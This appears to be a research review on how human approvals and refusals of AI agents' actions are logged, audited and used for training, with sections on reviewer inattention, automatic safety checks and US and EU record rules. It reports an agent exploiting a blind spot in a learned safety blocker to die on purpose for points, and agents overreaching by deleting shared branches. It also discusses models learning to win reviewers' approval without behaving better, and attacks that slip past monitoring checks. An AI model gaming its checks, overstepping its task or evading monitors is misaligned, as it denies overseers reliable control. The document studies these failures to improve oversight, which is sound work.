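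In the example, a reviewer who read every request would still approve 96% of them, because most of the actions are good, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that they know are bad.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

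If an attentive reviewer would refuse 90% of such commands, these figures imply that testers were paying attention to about 19% of requests early on and 6% later. At 6% attention, an approval in the example would lower the chance that the action was bad only from 2% to 1.9%. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click from the start. Anthropic used the study to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

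Approval rates for agents' code have also risen as reviewers gained experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines were about a fifth less frequent in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

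Surveys suggest that many people notice themselves becoming less careful about permission requests over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful, although 48% still believed they read requests carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 users chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

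Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful about the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way, even after allowing for how much they used agents.

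Some approval prompts are hard to judge however carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

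Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users who turn off the prompts may still be watching, and their most useful refusals may be interruptions, which a log of answered prompts would miss.

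### Approving more than the task requires

People also approve unnecessary actions when the prompts are clear and few. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who had to answer every request approved 40% of these.

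Some of those approvals probably reflect what people wanted. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but sounds helpful. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. An approval may therefore mean that someone welcomed the extra help or that they didn't notice it, and the log doesn't record which.

A second group set rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still decided most cases one by one, but they saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18. Even so, 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead. The group should have caught more if fatigue were the main problem. Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful.

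Over-trust can also affect how people view their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

### Learning from interventions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) showed how a person's refusals could train an automatic replacement for that person. The person watched an agent learn to play a video game and blocked any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers stored every action along with whether the person had blocked it, and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker took over from the person.

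The agents caused none of the simple catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat an easy part of the game and score more points. The first Blocker prevented this until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger, and began dying on purpose again.

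Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train that Blocker. After retraining, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level. The person's decisions were valuable, but a small number of wrong labels had made the Blocker much less effective.

They also worked out how much human time this approach needs:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

Here *t* is the time to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions per catastrophic action, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is a little over four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Refusals take longer to collect as agents improve, which is a reason to keep the ones people have already made.

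Inattention further increases the number of requests needed to collect refusals. The reviewer in the example refuses 54 bad actions in every 10,000 requests, so collecting 120 such refusals would take about 22,000 requests. A fully attentive reviewer would need about 6,700.

Later work on robots uses interventions in several ways, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews. In the HG-DAgger method, a person decides when to take control, and the robot learns to copy what the person does. This works only if the person does the task well. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so it can learn from someone who recognises a mistake but corrects it badly. HIL-SERL stores the corrections both as demonstrations and as part of the robot's own experience. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a backup.

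A refused tool call is closest to the RLIF case, because the reviewer objects without showing what the agent should have done. The mistake may also have come before the refused call. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. If an agent has opened the wrong database, the reviewer may not notice until the agent asks to delete a table. Penalising only that request could teach the agent to avoid deleting tables instead of checking which database it is in.

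Interruptions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Treating every interruption as a negative reward would penalize the agent even when it had already helped enough.

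Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on most plans, is a modern counterpart of the Blocker, although it relies mainly on written instructions. It allows harmless tool calls, such as reading a file, and uses a language model to check riskier ones. In the version Anthropic describes, a quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

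Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

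In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. This is good evidence that an automatic check can outperform an inattentive person, at least on clearly dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence of how the check compares with a careful person, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### A refusal as a choice between options

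To learn from a refusal, a system needs some account of why the person refused. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. When someone switches off a robot, the options are to let it carry on with its plan or to make it stop where it is. With two options, the paper's formula for the person's choice reduces to the Bradley–Terry model used in preference training, so a refusal works like a comparison in which "do nothing" beats the proposed action. The refusal doesn't show how the action compares with anything else.

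The learner therefore needs information about which options the person had. Suppose an agent asks to email all 500 of a company's customers, and the prompt offers only "approve" and "refuse". The reviewer would prefer to try the email on ten customers first, but would rather send it to everyone than to no one, and so approves. If the learner treats a trial as one of the available options, it will infer that the reviewer prefers emailing everyone to running a trial, the reverse of their actual preference. More approvals of this kind would strengthen this error.

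*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied such errors in simulations where a robot crosses a grid that contains lava. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so its estimate of what the person wanted was badly wrong.

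In tests with randomly chosen options, a wrong assumption about which options the person had usually did not change the robot's behaviour. The worst results came when the robot assumed the person had a best option that they didn't have and also left out some that they did. The tests used small artificial worlds, so the results show what can go wrong more than how often it does.

Refusals of real agents raise the same problem. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study preferred to delete files personally, even when the agent had a good reason for deleting them. A learner that considered only "delete" and "keep" would conclude from the refusal that the files should stay.

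A refusal may also apply to one action or to a whole approach. The same interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging a program. The agent then stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. When someone won't let an agent read a password file, a single "refuse" button doesn't record whether the agent may get the password elsewhere or shouldn't use it at all.

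People's answers to permission requests depend on the options they are given. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system whose "Always Allow" button covered only a limited area, such as one folder, instead of everything a tool could do. Users granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary button. Training that ignored this difference might treat the higher rate as a sign of greater trust in the agent, when users had only been offered a safer choice.

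### Training on refusals and holding some back

The case for training on refusals is that it teaches agents limits nobody thought to write down. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's rules, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Listing every such misunderstanding in advance would be hard, but a refusal records one when it happens.

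Training on refusals also mainly discourages bad actions, even though many refusals are mistaken. In the example, people refuse 27% of bad actions and 0.6% of good ones. Leaving refusals out of training can be worse than including the mistaken ones, as Cursor found when its model learned to make invalid tool calls because training ignored those calls.

An agent trained with penalties still needs a safeguard. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the trained agent attempted a catastrophic action about once every 100 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the randomness in its choices. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting what the penalties had taught it.

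The main argument against training on refusals is that a model may learn to win approval without behaving better. The refusal rate after training won't settle whether this has happened, because it also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer pays attention to a share *q* of requests and a share *b* of actions are bad, then in the example

$$\text{refusal rate}=q\,\big[0.9\,b+0.02\,(1-b)\big]$$

Suppose the rejection rate falls from 1.13% to 0.64% after training. The share of bad actions may have fallen from 2% to 0.15%, which would be an excellent result. But the rejection rate would fall just as much if the agent had not improved at all and the reviewer's attention had dropped from 30% to 17%.

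Developers can better test whether an agent has learned from refusals by holding some back from training. They recreate the situation that led to each one and check whether the new agent asks to take the same action or one with the same effect. Since the agent never trained on these cases, it can't pass by having memorized them. The test also needs situations where people approved the action for good reason, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

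A single session may contain ten nearly identical requests, so splitting them between training and testing would put most of the test answers in the training data. Developers can avoid this by holding back whole sessions for testing. Holding back every refusal of one kind, such as those about deleting shared files, is a harder test of whether the model has learned a general limit.

Developers also have to avoid tuning the system on the test cases. Anthropic used its 52 real cases to adjust auto mode's first check and decide what information the model should see, so the reported miss rate may be somewhat too low. In later, stricter work, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research shared one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the check, and then tested the result on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier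 version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Refusals are so rare that collecting enough to hold back for testing takes a lot of work. To measure a miss rate of around 17% to within 5 percentage points, developers need about 220 bad actions. At the rate in the example, collecting that many would take about 40,000 requests, and someone would have to separate the bad actions from a similar number of good ones that the reviewer refused by mistake. An organisation with only a few dozen refusals may do better to use them all for testing, since training on so few would do little to improve a model.

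The test set also needs new cases from time to time. The Road Runner agent caused few deaths until it found a situation unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and refusals set aside for testing from the first few hours of play would probably not have included that situation either.

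## What to record about rejected outputs and how to use it

To recreate a refused action for a test, developers need the agent's input, the exact action it proposed and the state of the system at that moment. If the log contains only the word "refused", they can count refusals and do little else. Most of the missing facts are easy to save when the reviewer decides, but hard or impossible to recover later.

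### One record for each proposal

The table shows a record for one of the coding agent's 1,000 changes. The agent changed how the program calculates refunds, and the reviewer rejected the change by mistake.

| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 417; 9 March, 14:02 | Counting proposals and noticing deleted records |
| Input | "Refunds are sometimes a cent too low"; program version 8c1e | Recreating the situation |
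| Full output | 12-line change to the refund function | Training on the answer, or running it in a sandbox |
| Features | Risky (payment code); passed all tests | Approval rates and weights for each kind of change |
| Alternatives shown | None | Knowing what the reviewer could choose from |
| Versions | Agent 3.2; review software 1.9 | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the reviewers |
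| Probability of writing it | Log-probability −41.7 | Training a newer model on an old answer |
| Probability of showing it | 1 | Estimating the quality of hidden proposals |
| Decision | Rejected | Predicting approval |
| Reason | Wrong result: "Should round each item, not the total" | Finding recurrent faults |
| Reviewer and time spent | R3; 95 seconds | Comparing reviewers and noticing inattention |
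| Replacement used | R3's own 9-line change | Pairing the rejected answer with a preferred one |
| Later outcome | Sound; audited 2 April with a 20% chance of selection; correct on 1,000 past refunds | Measuring faults and mistaken rejections |

The probability of writing an output comes from the model, and software usually stores it as a logarithm because the probability of any long text is tiny. Developers need this probability to weight old outputs when they train a newer model. The probability of showing an output to a reviewer depends on any filter between the model and the reviewer. With a fixed filter, that probability is always 0 or 1 unless the system also shows a random share of the outputs it would otherwise hide.

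The decision field needs five values: accepted, edited, rejected, ignored and not shown. If the software stores the last three as "not accepted", nobody can separate them later. For an edited proposal, the record should contain both the agent's version and the final one, so that the agent doesn't get credit for a person's corrections. The record should also include a separate outcome for the replacement. For example, if the refund rules require rounding the total, R3's version introduced a fault that the agent's didn't have.

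Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a detailed record format for coding agents. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and they don't report any results from using the format. It logs each prompt, tool call and reply, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that ran. However, naming the human reviewers is optional, and the format has no field for their verdict or reason. The software produces its signed summary only when someone commits the code, so an edit the reviewer rejected before then would appear only in the session log. The signature shows whether the summary was later changed, but it doesn't prevent deletion. Numbering the proposals consecutively helps auditors detect deletions, because a jump from 416 to 418 shows that a record is missing.

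### Reasons and storage

Choosing a reason from a menu is quicker than writing a comment, and the answers are easier to analyse. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training unit about a fictional retailer, puts the time to choose a category at 3 seconds. Its sample code lists wrong policy interpretation, outside authority, insufficient context, customer tier mismatch, incorrect calculation and "other". Every named category describes a fault in the proposal. A manager who turned down a correct refund because a colleague had already paid it would have to choose "other".

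Google's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of its design guidebook, recommends feedback options that don't overlap and that cover every case. For the code reviewer, that would mean adding "correct, but not needed" and "couldn't tell". Letting reviewers skip the question also seems sensible, since someone in a hurry may otherwise pick whichever option is at the top.

Logging every request can add noticeably to a product's storage costs. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so at 2 kilobytes each, a full log would grow by 800 gigabytes a day. Cursor's developers could keep daily counts of every decision and save the full text of a random 1%, which would take 8 gigabytes a day. They would have to record the sampling rate so that they can count each saved suggestion as a hundred. Users refuse agents' actions so rarely that it makes more sense to keep every refusal.

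For a smaller system, staff time probably costs more than disk space. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), one company needed about 32 person-hours to set up logging for its AI workflows with an open-source tool.

### An audit of the running example

The outcome field takes the most work to fill in, because someone has to check each proposal again. The developers can instead check a sample, such as a random 20% of the 340 rejected changes and a random 10% of the 660 accepted ones, and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection.

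| | Re-examined | Mistakes expected | Each counts as | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 68 of 340 | 14 sound | 5 | 70 | 43 to 105 |
| Accepted | 66 of 660 | 3 faulty | 10 | 30 | 8 to 81 |

The developers would calculate these ranges if they found exactly 14 and 3 mistakes. Real audits will vary, and about one in 25 would find no faulty accepted changes.

The estimates imply 270 faults among the rejected changes and 30 among the accepted ones, or 30% of all proposals, with a range of about 26% to 34%. From the log alone, the developers could only tell that the fault rate was between 3% and 37%. The 134 checks are therefore enough for a useful measure of the agent, but they give a much less precise estimate of how many faults get past the reviewer. To estimate the number of faulty accepted changes to within about 10, the developers would have to re-examine around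 350 of the 660 accepted changes.

Breaking the results down by kind of change leaves even fewer cases in each group. The audit should find about 4 sound changes among 12 rejected routine ones, and 10 among 56 rejected risky ones. The reviewer is actually wrong more often when rejecting routine changes (33% of the time) than risky ones (18%), but a difference this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The developers could pool several audits, provided the agent and the reviewer haven't changed much in between.

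Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the estimates most where faults are rare. Suppose the auditor misjudges 5% of sound changes and 5% of faulty ones. Among the 66 accepted changes, the auditor would catch nearly all of the 3 faulty ones but also mark about 3 of the 63 sound ones as faulty. The estimate of faulty accepted changes would double from 30 to 60, while the estimate of sound rejected changes would rise only from 70 to 80.

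A second check of the six or so accepted changes that the auditor calls faulty would remove most of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the faults the auditor missed. Of the 30 faulty accepted changes, 19 have hidden faults and look fine on reading, so an auditor who only rereads the code might find one of the three faulty changes in the sample. The auditor has to run the code, preferably on cases the original tests didn't cover. Mixing accepted and rejected changes and hiding the original verdicts keeps the auditor from simply agreeing with the reviewer.

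### Matching the records to the use

| Use | What it needs most | Can it tolerate noisy reasons? | Does it need outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to win approval | Input, output, decision | Yes | No |
| Training a model to be right | Input, output | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring the system | A random sample with known chances of selection | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring reviewers | Reviewer, decision, kind of proposal | Yes | Yes |
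| Finding recurrent faults | Reason, comment, replacement | Yes, if someone checks the pattern | Not at first |
| Regression tests | Input, state of the system, correct result | No | Yes |

Training on single verdicts, as KTO does, doesn't use the reasons for rejections, so wrong reasons do no harm. Recorded reasons can still help a developer exclude rejections that had nothing to do with quality, such as those marked "correct, but not needed".

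Reasons matter more for finding recurrent faults, but they can be quite noisy and still be useful. Suppose 60 of the 340 rejected changes have the same fault, and reviewers choose the right category 70% of the time. The category would still contain about 42 of them, and an engineer who read a few would soon see the pattern. A fault that caused only three rejections could easily be missed.

Microsoft's example of a fictional retailer shows such a pattern, with 18% of rejected proposals concerning goods bought at a discount. The managers explained in their comments that the agent had offered to refund the list price of $129.99 to a customer who had paid $79.99. Without those comments, the 18% would not be enough to show a problem, because discounted goods might also make up 18% of the accepted proposals. Even this use of rejections therefore requires some record of what people accepted.

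The same training unit suggests prioritizing unfamiliar requests, common kinds of failure, and rejections where the agent was highly confident. This is a reasonable way to choose what to fix first, but the selected cases will be a poor sample for measuring the agent because they are unrepresentative. Nobody will know how unrepresentative they are unless the software records each case's chance of selection.

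Regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't come back, need the most accurate labels. Microsoft's sample pipeline turns rejections into such tests every month and labels each one "incorrect". Its guidance is that developers should not release an update that fails tests based on recent rejections. If the coding agent's developers turned all 340 rejected changes into tests, 70 of the tests would penalise sound work, and a better agent might fail more of them than a worse one.

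The pipeline is meant to keep only rejections with a clear reason. But a clear reason can be wrong, and the sample code also lets through rejections with no category. When nobody has recorded the correct action, the code uses the reviewer's comment instead. For change 417, the test would then require the agent to round each item, which is the fault that R3 introduced. An engineer should confirm both the fault and the correct result before adding a test. This is manageable because a test suite doesn't have to be representative, so a few dozen confirmed cases are more useful than hundreds of doubtful ones.

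### Measuring reviewers without policing them

The records can also show how often each reviewer is wrong, but this use deserves the most caution. If four people had shared the work equally, the audit would cover about 17 rejections from each. A reviewer with 3 mistaken rejections out of 17 could have a true error rate anywhere from 4% to 43%, so a ranking of the four would mostly reflect chance. A reviewer's error rate would also depend on how many risky changes they handle, regardless of their skill.

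Using such scores to judge staff could damage the data as well. If managers counted only mistaken rejections, reviewers would be safest approving anything doubtful. If managers counted minutes per review, reviewers could leave a window open while doing something else, and the times would no longer help detect inattention.

For most purposes, the log needs only a stable code for each reviewer, such as R3. An analyst can then compare strict and lenient reviewers or notice that approvals are getting faster, without knowing anyone's name. In a team of four, colleagues may still guess who R3 is, so it also helps to restrict access and publish only team totals. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* recorded usage by client organisation, not by person. Recording individual overseers would have required changes to its login and logging systems and, according to the paper, might conflict with data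 privacy.

### Private and harmful content

Users may not realise that dismissing a suggestion creates data. Google's guidebook advises developers to tell people and get their permission before logging this behaviour, and to let them opt out. Opting out can skew the data if, for example, programmers who work on confidential code do so more often, because a model trained on the remaining data will learn less about that kind of code. This is a reason to interpret the data carefully, but it doesn't justify making it harder to opt out.

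Rejected outputs can be more sensitive than accepted ones, because people often reject an output for containing something it shouldn't. For example, an agent might try to email a customer's medical details to the wrong address. If the reviewer rejects the email, it is never sent, but a complete log keeps a copy.

*Traccia* (2026), a platform for recording what AI systems do, removes or replaces sensitive information before storing a record. This redaction can also remove the reason for the rejection. Without the medical details, the refused email looks harmless, and a model trained on it might learn to avoid ordinary emails. The software should replace the missing details with a label, such as "medical details of a third party". An engineer can later replace the label with invented details for a test.

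Harmful material needs similar treatment. An archive of rejected answers may include working attack code or instructions for making a weapon, and anyone who steals the archive gets that material already sorted. Developers can keep the dangerous text in a separate store that few people can open, with an early deletion date, and leave only the category, decision and model version in the main log. If the law forbids keeping the material, they can still count the rejection, which is enough to calculate approval rates but not for training or tests.

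### Declined loan applications in US law

American lenders have to keep records of the people they turn down. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, gives the official text in *§ 1002.12 Record retention*. A lender must keep every application, approved or declined, any written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice of its decision, and any statement of reasons it gave the applicant.

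Lenders must keep the records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit. For businesses with revenue above $1 million and some kinds of trade credit, they must keep them for at least 60 days, or 12 months if the applicant asks in writing for the lender to explain its decision or keep the records. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep them until the case ends. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for examiners updated in July, still gives the general periods of 25 and 12 months after other parts of the regulation changed in April.

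These files are useful for reject inference, but they have gaps. A lender may tell declined applicants that they have the right to ask for reasons instead of giving the reasons, so some files may contain no statement of reasons. If a computer makes the decision from typed-in data alone, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* generally allows the lender to keep only those data, not the whole application. The files also leave out anything a loan officer noticed but never wrote down.

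Lenders also have a reason to record less. In May 2026 the CFPB finished revising its separate rule on reporting small-business loan data. The revision drops the reasons for denials, along with pricing data, to reduce the burden on lenders, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Without these data, lenders also face less risk of discrimination claims, the law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB substantially scales back section 1071 small business lending rule*. Lenders must comply with the revised rule from 1 January 2028, according to *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They still have a general duty to keep declined applications.

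Lenders may also avoid audits for fear of creating evidence. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary "self-tests" from use in legal proceedings if the lender corrects any likely violations. But under the CFPB's manual, this protection doesn't cover information that a lender derives from its existing loan files, so a lender that only rereads declined applications would probably get no protection.

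### Logs and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for hiring and judging creditworthiness but not usually ordinary coding assistants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.

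The article lists required log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record when the system was in use, the database it searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the results. The list doesn't include searches that found no match. It also omits what the verifiers decided, so a system could meet the requirements without recording how often people overruled a match.

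Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, say otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same rule for the organisation that uses the system, which must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

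None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

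*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when someone checked the system, how people repaired misunderstandings and who made the final decision. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't mention any of these. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding compliance gaps, treats a log that covers only a sample of events as a defect. If regulators agree, the 1% sample that saves storage for a code editor would not be acceptable for a hiring system.

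Oversight is a separate duty from recording. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording rule without showing that anyone could oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU data-protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the decisions.

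An audit of outcomes can test this. In the running example, the reviewer reduced the fault rate from 30% among all proposals to 4.5% among accepted ones, but also rejected 70 sound changes. The number of rejections alone would not show any benefit, because rejecting the same number of changes, 340, at random would leave the fault rate at about 30%.
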